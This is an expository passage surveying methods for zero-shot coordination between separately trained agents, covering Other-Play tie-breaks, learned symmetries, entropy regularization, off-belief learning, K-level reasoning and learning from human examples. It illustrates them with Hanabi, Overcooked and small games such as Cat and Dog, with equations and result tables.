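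Treutlein and colleagues address this by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, gives each a score that doesn't depend on labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the score comes from a second neural network with random weights, which assigns a number to every possible course of the game. The designers use the same random seed for this network, so they rank the policies in the same way. With up to 32 policies per designer, cross-play came close to the optimum in the two-lever game and in a variant with three levers. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break is optimal in the label-free game, and that no designer gains by being the only one to switch to another algorithm.

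However, Treutlein and colleagues regard this solution as a reason to reject their formalization of the problem. A shared random seed for the tie-break is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without those. Some tie-breaks would be easier to justify. For example, "repeat what worked" is simpler than "switch after success", and two designers might choose it independently. In other games, every optimal policy looks arbitrary. One such game is their three-lever variant, which gives one player an extra task in the last round, so the rules distinguish the players. Any policy that maximizes J_OP uses this difference to decide which player switches levers after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, but that does not maximize J_OP.

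They propose instead that designers should be able to share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal definition to later work.

### Learned symmetries

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. For Hanabi the list is obvious, but for a large game without a tidy rule sheet, finding the symmetries by computation can be infeasible. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, learn relabellings from play and use a looser definition. They call a relabelling an expected return symmetry if it turns every policy with the best self-play score into another policy with the best self-play score. (The policies in question mostly take good actions but never rule out the others, so the definition also covers situations that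 perfect play would avoid.)

Every ordinary symmetry meets this definition, and so do some other relabellings. In one small game, two players can match on either of two actions. The two matches lead through different states and give rewards at different points, but the total reward is 1 in both cases. Swapping the actions changes the game's transitions, so it is not an ordinary symmetry, but it still turns one good convention into the other.

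In Hanabi, each simulated designer trained six ordinary agents and picked 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, the designer trained a network to relabel what the agents observed so that they still scored well with the two actions exchanged. The designer kept the eleven relabellings that best preserved the score and ran Other-Play with them. Each average in the table covers five designers, all of whom used independent PPO.

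| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| with Other-Play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| with Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Colour permutations helped this learner only modestly, while eleven relabellings that nobody had specified in advance closed most of the gap. This fits the failure of Hu and colleagues' worst pair, which was caused by a convention that involved no particular colour.

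The second large test, in Overcooked V2, a revised version of the cooking game, is less convincing. Average cross-play scores among five agents rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from about 162 to 28. Muglich and colleagues stress that the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank, but this was mainly because of the fall in self-play scores. The new agents were consistent with one another but performed poorly.

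The learned relabellings don't solve the tie between repeating and switching either. With two levers, no relabelling of actions and observations turns a repeater into a switcher, so the method fails. The tie doesn't arise in a version with three levers and one point for each match. After a match, repeating is the only move that singles out one lever, because the other two are interchangeable, and after a miss both players can move to the lever that neither has pulled. In this version, five simulated designers all recovered exactly the six permutations of the levers. Muglich and colleagues add that the method's success depends heavily on the policies from which it learns the relabellings.

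### Entropy regularization

Forkel and colleagues reach the same goal without a list of symmetries, by changing one number in ordinary training. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

entropy = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Entropy is 0 for a player who always takes the same action. With three actions, it peaks at about 1.1, when each has a probability of one third. Learning algorithms such as PPO commonly add a small entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient α, to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. Forkel and colleagues find that earlier work on Overcooked used an α of at most 0.1 and sometimes as little as 0.005.

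They prove that every cooperative game of this kind has a finite threshold for α. Above the threshold, training reaches the same symmetry-equivariant policy wherever it starts. Agents from different starting points therefore score as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

The one-move game shows how this works. When training with the bonus comes to rest, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(payoff/α), where the payoff is what the action earns on average with the partner. Left earns 4(p − q) more than right, where p and q are the probabilities of left and right, so at rest

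ln(p/q) = 4(p − q)/α

Equal probabilities always satisfy this equation. For small α there are two more solutions, one favouring left and one favouring right, which are the two conventions. To find where they disappear, suppose p and q are both close to some value m. The equation's left side is then about (p − q)/m, so a small lead for left grows if 4/α is larger than 1/m and dies out if it is smaller. The threshold is therefore α = 4m. With p = q = m, left earns 1 − 2m and safe earns 1, so m/(1 − 2m) = exp(−2m/α). At the threshold the right side is exp(−1/2), which gives m ≈ 0.27 and α ≈ 1.1. Forkel and colleagues trained five agents at each of six coefficients and placed the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, which agrees with this value.

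The proof for games in general starts with an α so large that the reward hardly matters. Training then only evens out the probabilities, so its only stationary point is the uniformly random policy. Entropy falls in every direction from that policy, so a small amount of reward moves the stationary point slightly without splitting it in two. A large α also pulls every policy close to this point, which rules out other stationary points further away. Relabelling a stationary point by a symmetry also gives a stationary point, since rewards and entropy don't depend on labels. If only one exists, relabelling must leave it unchanged, which means the policy is equivariant.

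The theorem covers an idealized learner that stores a separate number for each action after each possible history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for training with noisy gradient estimates and finite steps, which is how real training works. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still conjecture it is true.

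How the bonus enters the calculation also matters. In a common alternative, the player's objective also counts the entropy of later turns, which favors actions that lead to situations with many equally good options. Forkel and colleagues construct a counterexample by adding a second round to the one-move game. The pair reaches this round only if they scored 2 in the first, and all ten of its actions give zero reward. Under the alternative, raising α strengthens the pair's incentive to reach the second round, and therefore to agree on left or right.

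### Greedification

An agent trained with a large entropy bonus often plays bad moves, because the bonus rewards randomness. In the one-move game at α = 1.2, it plays safe only 44 per cent of the time and goes left and right 28 per cent each, so two such agents average 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore apply what they call greedification, which changes the policy after training so that it always takes its most probable action and chooses evenly at random if there is an exact tie. In this game, both players then always play safe and earn 1.

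Greedification keeps a policy equivariant. Once training converges, an action's probability rises with its expected payoff against the partner that training produced, so the most probable action also has the highest expected payoff. A designer working alone can find the threshold by training a few agents at each of several values of the entropy coefficient α, greedifying them, and raising α until their cross-play score equals their self-play score.

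### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier turns. The settings were fairly standard apart from the entropy coefficient. They trained four agents for each entry in the table below, or five for the five-player game, and greedified all of them. The higher entropy coefficient was 0.08 with five players and 0.05 otherwise.

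| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. Forkel and colleagues had chosen 0.05 as the best setting in an earlier search, so they trained new agents for this table to avoid reporting just the luckiest of many results. The two-player score of 24.45 is above the 24.30 reached by the strongest specialized method, a variant of off-belief learning, which starts from the literal meaning of hints. With three players, the plain LSTM scored 24.28, slightly below the 24.47 of Forkel and colleagues' own version of off-belief learning. A network that processes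 public and private information separately scored 24.55.

These margins are small and rest on a handful of agents. The reported standard errors, mostly 0.02 or 0.03 for the best methods, come from a formula that treats the pairs in a cross-play matrix as independent. Forkel and colleagues point out that they are not, but kept the formula to match earlier work and because training a single two-player agent takes more than 40 hours. At the low coefficient, results varied a great deal between groups of agents. Another four two-player agents with what appear to be the same settings averaged 22.78 in cross-play, against 15.45 in the table. The size of the jump from the low to the high coefficient is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, although the jump occurs for every number of players.

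Agents trained with different coefficients were also almost perfectly compatible, as long as both coefficients were high and close to each other. Two designers who have agreed only to "use a lot of entropy" may therefore not need to choose exactly the same value. Agents without memory of earlier turns needed a much higher coefficient. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents have to rely on very specialized conventions to communicate. The coefficient needed also depends on other training settings. When agents were trained to rely somewhat more on a learned estimate of future scores, cross-play at a coefficient of 0.05 dropped from 24.48 to 16.18.

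In some Overcooked layouts, cross-play among greedified agents kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.5, five times the highest value in the earlier work that Forkel and colleagues cite. They report tests only with other agents trained by reinforcement learning, not with people or human proxies, so a score of 24.45 measures agreement between runs of the same method.

### Where high entropy fails

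A policy that doesn't depend on the starting point can still be bad. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at entropy coefficients so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. Making the agents always choose their most probable action after training did not help.

Forkel and colleagues use a small game to show one cause of such failures. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on, leave it off, reveal the animal to Bob and lose 3 points, or end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob either takes 1 point or guesses the animal, which scores 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Two agents trained together can use the light as a code and score 10, but if one of them is paired with an agent that uses the reverse code, Bob will guess wrong every time. The best equivariant policy is to reveal the animal,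 which scores 7. Agents trained with an entropy coefficient between 8.1 and 8.5 found this policy when they always took their most probable action.

If revealing costs 8, the best equivariant policy still reveals and earns 2, but agents trained with a high entropy bonus no longer learn it. The bonus makes Bob guess wrong some of the time even when he can see the animal. If he always guesses and is right with probability c, revealing at a cost of 3 beats ending the game when c is above 0.70. At a cost of 8, c must be above 0.95. When the entropy coefficient is above the threshold, Bob guesses right less often than that, so Alice learns to end the game and take 1 point. Below the threshold, the agents go back to using the light as a code. Forkel and colleagues conclude that no coefficient leads to the best equivariant policy here.

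Another of their games has three actions, and the players score only if they choose the same one. Matching on either of the first two gives a reward of 3, and matching on the third gives 2. Against a partner who chooses nearly at random, each of the first two actions averages about 1 and the third about 0.67, so high entropy leads the agent to prefer the first two equally. After greedification it splits its choice between them, and a pair averages 1.5. The policy that maximizes J_OP always chooses the third action, which gives a pair 2.

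The lever game that motivated Other-Play has the same structure. Forkel and colleagues didn't run it, but their formula for the resting point predicts the result. If the partner pulls all ten levers about equally often, a 1-point lever earns about 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. The agent therefore gives each 1-point lever a slightly higher probability than the 0.9 lever, and greedification picks one of the nine 1-point levers. Two agents trained this way would match about one time in nine. High entropy selects the actions that work best with a partner who makes many mistakes, while Other-Play assumes a competent partner who may have labelled the game differently. Both methods lead to safe in the one-move game, but in the lever game only Other-Play finds the 0.9 lever, which two strangers can both identify.

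## Off-belief learning, which starts from what hints literally say

Other-Play stops agents from giving each colour its own meaning, but they can still agree privately that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". Off-belief learning starts from the literal meaning of a hint, which partners can understand without any agreement. If Alice names red, the cards she points at are red and the others are not, however she learned to play. An agent first learns to play as well as it can on that information alone, then adds inferences about why a partner acted as it did, one step at a time.

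*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training method. Three of the four people who proposed Other-Play also worked on the method. It first produces a grounded policy, which interprets past actions using only what the rules guarantee they reveal.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues test the idea on a small game, of which Forkel and colleagues' game with the light is a variant. A wall separates Alice from Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and does one of four things:

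- bail, which ends the game for 1 point
- remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a cost of 5 points
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free

If Alice hasn't bailed, Bob either bails for 0.5 points or guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

A pair that trains together can score 10 by using the light as a code. "On" can mean either cat or dog, and the rules give no reason to prefer one meaning. When Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents and paired them with one another, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

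If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability q, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. Removing the wall always earns −5 + 10 = 5, because Bob then sees the animal. Signalling is therefore better on average only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger, q is 0.5 and signalling averages 0.

Now suppose Bob treats the light as though Alice had set it at random. He learns nothing from it, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he bails for 0.5. Alice can foresee that using the light will earn 0.5, bailing will earn 1 and removing the wall will earn 5, so she removes the wall. All of Hu and colleagues' agents learned to do this at the first level of off-belief learning, and they scored 5 both with each other and with their own copies.

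Other-Play would also lead Alice to remove the wall, because cat and dog are interchangeable. But if the reward for correctly guessing "cat" were 10.1 and the penalty for turning on the light were 0.01, no relabelling would leave the payoffs unchanged, and Other-Play would amount to self-play. The two codes would still tie, with an average payoff of 10.045, so separate runs could still choose different ones. A Bob who ignored the light would still bail, since guessing "cat" would be worth only 0.05 to him, and Alice would still remove the wall.

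The same reasoning applies to the version where revealing the animal loses 8 points, in which Forkel and colleagues found that high entropy fails. If Bob ignores the light but guesses correctly when he sees the animal, revealing it is worth 2 points. Ending the game is worth only 1, so Alice reveals the animal.

### One policy for the past and another for the future

In off-belief learning, the agent learns a policy, π₁, and uses a second, fixed policy, π₀, only to interpret past moves. At each turn, the best action is the one that would score highest if all earlier moves had come from π₀ and all later moves came from π₁.

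Let τ be the full history of a game, including the hidden cards, and let τⁱ be the part that player i has seen. The player's belief about the hidden part is

B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

and the value of an action a is

Q(a | τⁱ) = E[ R(s, a) + V(τ′) ], with τ drawn from B(τ | τⁱ)

Here s is the current state in τ, R is the immediate reward, τ′ is the history after the action, and V(τ′) is the average score from then on if everyone plays π₁. The policy π₁ chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). When the temperature T is small, π₁ nearly always picks an action with the highest Q, choosing evenly among exact ties.

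Bayes' rule gives the belief as

P(τ | τⁱ, π₀) ∝ P(τ) × P(observations | τ) × P(actions | τ, π₀)

If π₀ chooses at random without regard to the cards, the last factor is the same for every possible τ and cancels. The player's belief then depends only on the probabilities of the deal and on what the rules revealed, including the literal content of every hint.

In Hanabi the factor cancels almost exactly. A small difference remains because a random player can choose only among legal moves, and the number of legal moves depends on the partner's hand. If Bob holds five colours and five ranks, Alice can give ten different hints and has up to 20 moves. If his five cards are all red, with five ranks, she has at most 16. Any particular discard is then slightly more likely, so a discard by Alice gives Bob weak evidence that he holds few colours. Fukushima and colleagues therefore describe the belief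 at this level as close to the literal one but not identical.

A grounded Alice still chooses hints to help Bob, and she expects him to act sensibly on their literal meaning. In the earlier position with the red 1 and the useless yellow 1, naming red is not enough to make a grounded Bob play. If she then names the 1s, he knows which card is the red 1. The pair uses two hint tokens where most human partners would need one.

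### Why training has only one solution

In self-play, Alice's use of the light and Bob's interpretation of it influence each other, so a chance pattern early in training can determine both. Off-belief learning stops Alice's use from influencing Bob's interpretation, because his interpretation depends only on π₀, which doesn't change during training.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and temperature T above zero lead to exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, π₀ determines the player's belief and the rules determine the rewards, so each action has one value and the formula for π₁ gives one set of probabilities. With the policy for the last turn fixed, each action on the turn before also has one value. Because the game has a limited number of turns, the argument eventually reaches the first. Two designers who agree on π₀ and T will therefore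 compute the same policy, and their agents will score as well together as copies of one agent would.

They also prove that π₁ scores at least as well as π₀, except for a loss of at most T/e per turn (e ≈ 2.718) due to the small amount of randomness in π₁. However, π₁ need not be an equilibrium. A level 1 Bob reads Alice's hints as random although she chose them with care, so he could often do better by changing his reading while she keeps her policy.

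The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves and hiding the first from the second player. In the game with left, right and safe, the second player then treats the first move as random. Left and right each have an expected payoff of (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or one third, and safe pays 1, so the second player chooses safe and the pair earns 1.

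A unique policy can still be a poor one, as in the ten-lever game. Off-belief learning fails there for the same reason high entropy does. If the first pull is random, a 1-point lever is worth slightly more to the second player than the 0.9-point lever. The second player therefore splits evenly among the nine 1-point levers, the first player can do no better than the same, and they match one time in nine.

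### Training on imagined hands

A program can calculate every belief and value exactly in a small game, but Hanabi has too many possible histories. The program also cannot rely on random play to reach interesting positions. With 20 moves to choose from, random players have about a one in ten trillion chance of making a particular sequence of ten moves.

Hu and colleagues instead train a belief model, a neural network that estimates a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen. It learns from games between players who follow π₀, and it predicts the hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest. The agents then play ordinary games with their current version of π₁, and the learning on each turn happens in an imagined copy of the game:

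1. Bob chooses an action based on what he has seen.
2. The belief model draws a hand that he might hold if Alice had followed π₀ so far.
3. The program gives him that hand in a copy of the game and carries out his action there.
4. Alice responds in the copy with the current π₁.
5. Bob's estimate of the value of his action moves towards the result.

Hu and colleagues call this a fictitious transition. If r′ stands for the rewards in the copy and τ′ for Bob's history there, the target for his estimate is

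r′(t) + r′(t+1) + max Q(a | τ′(t+2))

where the maximum is over his possible actions on his next turn.

Suppose Alice has started to name red only when Bob's red card is a playable 1. In the real games his card is always a 1 when she does this, so ordinary training would teach him to play it. In the copies, it is a 1 only three times in ten, so playing it loses a life the other seven times. Bob learns to wait for more information, and Alice has no reason to keep using the code.

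Hu and colleagues note that ordinary agents given the grounded belief as an extra input would still develop conventions. Off-belief learning instead changes the results that the agent learns from, so it needs a simulator that can replace a player's hand.

### Adding inference in levels

A player who reads nothing into a partner's choices misses useful evidence. To recover some of it, Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure. A random π₀ produces the level 1 policy. Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, so a level 2 player interprets past moves as those of a sensible partner who relied on literal meanings. Level 3 uses level 2 in the same way, and so on. At every level, players assume everyone will play well from then on.

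For example, suppose the red stack has reached 3 and the other stacks are empty. Bob holds a red 4, and none of his other cards is red or a 4. If he can see no other reds, seven red cards are unaccounted for, and two of them are 4s. If Alice names red, Bob would see a 2 in 7 (29 per cent) chance that the card is playable. If she names 4s, the chance is only 2 in 10. A level 1 Alice will therefore tend to name red first. If all the stacks had reached 3, she would name 4s, because Bob could then play the card whatever its colour.

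A level 2 Bob can use this tendency. If level 1 players hint red three times as often when the card is playable as when it isn't, a red hint raises the chance that it is playable from 29 to 55 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that higher-level conventions develop this way, from the order in which level 1 agents give colour and rank hints. These conventions are less arbitrary than those from self-play because two designers who start from the same random player should arrive at the same ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the convention gap, which measures how much less often plays fail than literal information predicts, rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

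In Cat and Dog, level 2 has no convention to learn from level 1. A level 1 Alice almost always removes the wall, and when she occasionally leaves it standing, her use of the light is unrelated to the animal. Every level should therefore score 5 in theory, but Hu and colleagues' runs began to diverge at higher levels, which they attribute to noise in rarely visited situations.

A little noise is enough to make Bob guess. Given the payoffs, he prefers guessing to bailing once he thinks one animal has a probability above 52.5 per cent. If he estimates this from 100 games in which the light was on, chance alone will put one animal above that mark about 60 per cent of the time. He will then start guessing, and Alice may learn to exploit his guesses as a code. Hu and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature or more regularization could prevent this.

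### Scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each of four levels and compared them with Other-Play agents that used the same network design and the auxiliary task. They also included the earlier SAD agents, which had different networks. All scores are for two-player games with strict scoring.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
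| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 gives an estimate of how well a pair can play without conventions. These agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28 per cent, but inspection showed that these cards were usually safe to play whatever their colour. They occasionally played a card they knew nothing about. Grounded players use up hints quickly, so risking a spare life on such a card can be their best move late in the game. The agents stopped gambling when they had only one life left.

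Clone Bot stands in for a human partner in these tests. Hu and colleagues trained it by behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict the moves people made, on 240,954 two-player games from Board Game Arena. They shuffled the colours at random during training, which raised the average score of two Clone Bots playing together from 19.93 to 21.01. In the tests, Clone Bot always made the move to which it gave the highest probability.

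No people played in these experiments, so Hu and colleagues were only predicting that off-belief agents would also do much better than Other-Play agents with real people. With the proxy, level 4 scored more than four points below a pair of Clone Bots. The advantage over Other-Play was still large, and level 1 already had it without using any human data.

Moving to a higher level did not always raise the score. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that names a card's rank when it wants its partner to play it, and with Color Bot, which names the colour. From level 1 to level 4, the score with Color Bot rose from 13.21 to 21.78. The score with Rank Bot rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4. The added conventions evidently suited some partners' habits better than others'.

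With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. With Clone Bot, level 2 scored highest, at 14.09, and level 4 scored 13.88. Both Clone Bot scores have standard errors of almost half a point, so going from level 2 to level 4 brought no measurable improvement.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts with a random player. Level 1 is a best response to that player, a policy trained to score as well as possible with it. Level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on. K-level reasoning differs from off-belief learning in that a level 1 player expects its partner to act at random in the future too.

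In Cat and Dog, a random Bob bails, guesses "cat" and guesses "dog" equally often, even if he can see the animal. Alice therefore expects (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17, from using the light and about −4.83 from removing the wall, so at level 1 she bails for 1 point. A level 2 Bob who trains only with her never gets a turn, so how he would read the light depends on his random starting point, and a level 3 Alice can learn to use whatever reading he has. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern with cognitive hierarchies, a related method in which each level trains with a mixture of the lower ones. Their agents bailed at level 1, had incompatible codes at higher levels, and never found the grounded solution in between.

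Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the training schedule makes a large difference. In sequential training, each of five levels trained for 24 hours with a finished version of the level below. In synchronous training, all five trained in parallel for 24 hours in total, and each regularly received an updated copy of the level below.

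| Level | Sequential, cross-play | Sequential, with Clone Bot | Synchronous, cross-play | Synchronous, with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 3.03 | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 7.64 | 15.67 | 9.95 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 8.80 | 20.67 | 13.38 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 12.33 | 21.05 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 13.03 | 22.14 | 15.86 |

Level 1 scores about 4 points when it is trained to expect a random partner, whereas level 1 of off-belief learning scores almost 21. A player who expects a random partner has no reason to give hints, because the partner won't act on them, and each further level has to correct part of this problem.

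The sequentially trained agents overfitted to their partners. A level 5 agent averaged 22.77 with the level 4 agent it had trained with and 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. The pair lost all three lives in 0.4 per cent of games with the training partner and in 19.8 per cent with the others. With synchronous training, the same change of partner lowered the average score only from 23.47 to 23.16.

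Cui and colleagues explain this by how policies change during training. Every policy starts out nearly random and becomes more predictable, so an agent whose partner is still training learns from a mixture of the partner's versions. That mixture is more random than the finished partner, so its actions reveal less about the hidden cards and the agent has to rely more on literal information. To check this, they trained one belief model on a finished level 1 policy and another on ten snapshots taken during that policy's training. The average prediction error was 1.58 with the finished policy and 1.70 with the snapshots.

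They also trained an extra agent in parallel as a best response to all the levels, with most weight on the top two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with Clone Bot. The second score beats the 16.00 they report for level 4 of off-belief learning, but the original paper reports 16.76. The two papers also give different numbers of games for training Clone Bot, 208,974 and 240,954, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence doesn't show which method works better with Clone Bot. K-level reasoning is simpler, because it needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can replace a player's hand.

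### When the belief model meets unfamiliar games

In off-belief learning, the agent uses its belief model in games unlike those the model was trained on. The level 1 model is trained on games between random players, who score close to zero. The agent soon scores about 20 points, so its games last much longer than those in the model's training data. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the model's estimates become unreliable.

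They counted how often the belief model proposed a possible hand, meaning one that fits the information both players share. A hand is impossible if, for example, it includes a green card where a hint has identified a red one. To make the problem more visible, they reduced the number of lives from three to two. They also ran a version without the usual check that rejects impossible hands. In that version, the model proposed a possible hand on only about 83 per cent of turns while the level 1 agent was training, and the agent's cross-play score was 16.71, compared with 20.17 with the check.

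Training the belief model on the better agent's games would give it longer games to learn from, but it would also learn what that agent's actions reveal, and at level 1 it is supposed to treat actions as random. Cui and colleagues therefore let the better agent choose the moves in the real game but take the training examples from imagined copies. On each turn, the current belief model draws a hand, a random player makes the next move in a copy with that hand, and the belief model learns from the result. The model thus trains on situations from the long games that good players reach, without learning to read meaning into their moves.

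With this change, the model produced a possible hand on more than 99.5 per cent of turns. Without the check, the level 1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15 and the level 3 score from 22.53 to 23.83. With the check, the gains were below one point at each level. Cui and colleagues call their procedure a heuristic because it only approximates the correct beliefs.

A second change is to how the agents train. An off-belief agent normally practises only with copies of itself, so a new partner can lead it into unfamiliar positions. Cui and colleagues let each agent and its belief model also learn from games with the levels directly above and below. In standard Hanabi with three lives, ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 in cross-play at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5, while the new version kept improving and reached 24.30. Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents later passed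 this score.

Cui and colleagues also counted which player ended the game by losing the third life. Five level 4 agents played Clone Bot in what appear to be 25,000 games, and 6,144 of them ended this way. The off-belief agent made the final mistake in 663 of these, or 11 per cent, and Clone Bot made it in the rest. One possible reason is that Clone Bot reads more into a hint than the agent intended, which grounding can't prevent because it only protects the agent from misreading its partner. For example, if Alice names red as a first step towards identifying a card, a player with human habits may play the card immediately.

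Training with 3,200 recorded Clone Bot games reduced the off-belief agent's fatal mistakes to 473. Its score with Clone Bot rose from 16.19 to 16.64, and each score has a standard error of about 0.2.

### Conventions formed during play

The main objection to off-belief learning is that it also discards conventions that two players develop during a game. Because the agent interprets the whole history as if it came from π₀, it cannot learn what a particular partner means by a signal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coordination, and reports that leading language models also often fail at Cat and Dog.

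Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds of Cat and Dog and learn the animal after each one. Level 1 players remove the wall every time and earn 50 points. If Alice instead uses the light in the first round, Bob can only guess, and they score 0 on average. Bob then learns what the light meant, and if Alice keeps the same code, they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, or 90 in total. A grounded Bob never benefits from this, because in round two he still treats the light in round one as random. Adding levels would not help, because a level 1 Alice doesn't use the light as a code, so a level 2 Bob has no reason to expect one.

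But learning during play also depends on an assumption about the partner. Bob has to expect Alice to repeat her code rather than switch, the same choice that Treutlein and colleagues found in their two-lever game. In each later round, using the light is better than removing the wall only if Bob is right more than 75 per cent of the time. People would probably pass that threshold, but separately trained agents might not.

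Jakob Foerster, who worked on off-belief learning, also co-wrote the 2026 paper. He and his co-authors accept the objection, but reply that under-coordination is still preferable to the more common failure, in which agents rely on brittle conventions and coordination breaks down completely. In a single round of Cat and Dog, removing the wall gives up 5 of the 10 points that a shared code would earn, while mismatched codes lose 10. The reply is weaker in a long game, where two players have time to recover from an early misunderstanding. Hayler and colleagues regard avoiding under-coordination without losing robustness as an open problem.

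Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a game, and that their method does not capture this. They add that people discard as predictably as possible, so that partners can rely on it even when they are unsure of each other's beliefs. H-Group's rule of discarding the oldest unhinted card is an example. Hu and colleagues conclude that adapting during a game will require fundamentally new methods.

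*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with a varied population of partners. Some follow a single convention and others can adapt to several, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer it towards the best convention they can both follow. In tests with partners that could follow more than one convention, the agent did better than existing methods for playing with unfamiliar teammates. Unlike off-belief learning, this method needs partners to practise with, and what the agent learns about adapting depends on which conventions those partners use.

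## Imitation and human-regularized learning from recorded games

Off-belief learning derives its conventions from the rules of the game and an imagined random player. The third response to private codes is based on the claim that people's conventions can't be derived this way, because they depend on what particular groups happened to adopt. For example, H-Group and Referential Sieve players take the same colour hint to point to different cards. Both groups play the same game, so a method that uses only the rules produces the same partner for both, and that partner can fully suit at most one of them. Producing a partner that suits the other group requires evidence of how that group plays.

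Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, make a similar argument about driving. Cars that train together in a simulator may learn to avoid every crash and still drive on the wrong side of the road when they join real traffic. More training in the simulator would not help, since traffic flows equally well on either side, but watching a few real cars would show them which side to use.

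Measurements from Hanabi support this. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that people's plays on hanab.live fail 26.2 percentage points less often than literal information predicts. This difference, called the convention gap, is 21.7 points for level 5 of off-belief learning. In a second sample from the site, the human gap is 27.6 points, but the sample excludes every game that ended on a third misplay, which automatically raises the figure. Casual players, who may not know the site's written conventions, may infer less. The gap measures only how much players infer from hints, so a large gap doesn't prove that reasoning from the rules couldn't have led to the same inferences.

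### Choosing a convention from a few examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, assumes that the group an agent will join has already settled on an equilibrium. The agent has a simulator of the game and a small set of examples, each a state and the action a group member took in it. The examples are too few to teach the agent how to play, but they only have to identify the group's equilibrium, and a game has far fewer equilibria than policies.

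In principle the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the examples most likely. Large games have too many for that, so Lerer and Peysakhovich add the examples to ordinary self-play. Each agent adjusts its policy π to increase

expected score + w × Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the examples (s, a) in D and w sets their weight. In the one-move game with left, right and safe, a learner that starts out slightly more likely to go right ends up always going right. If the group it will join goes left, one example may be enough to turn that small lead around, and self-play does the rest.

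Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to each other. Every starting policy leads to some equilibrium, and an equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies that lead to it. The proof covers games in which, when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does too. In such games, overwriting the starting policy with the observed actions never takes it out of the basin of the group's equilibrium, and some observations bring in policies that would otherwise have led to a different equilibrium.

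The examples should affect only where training starts. In a game where five players choose A or B and each earns a point for every other player who makes the same choice, the equilibria are all A and all B. If the method forces one player to keep choosing A, it creates a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. As a precaution, a designer can reduce w, the weight on the examples, to zero during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it constant and found that the resulting policies still fitted the group's conventions.

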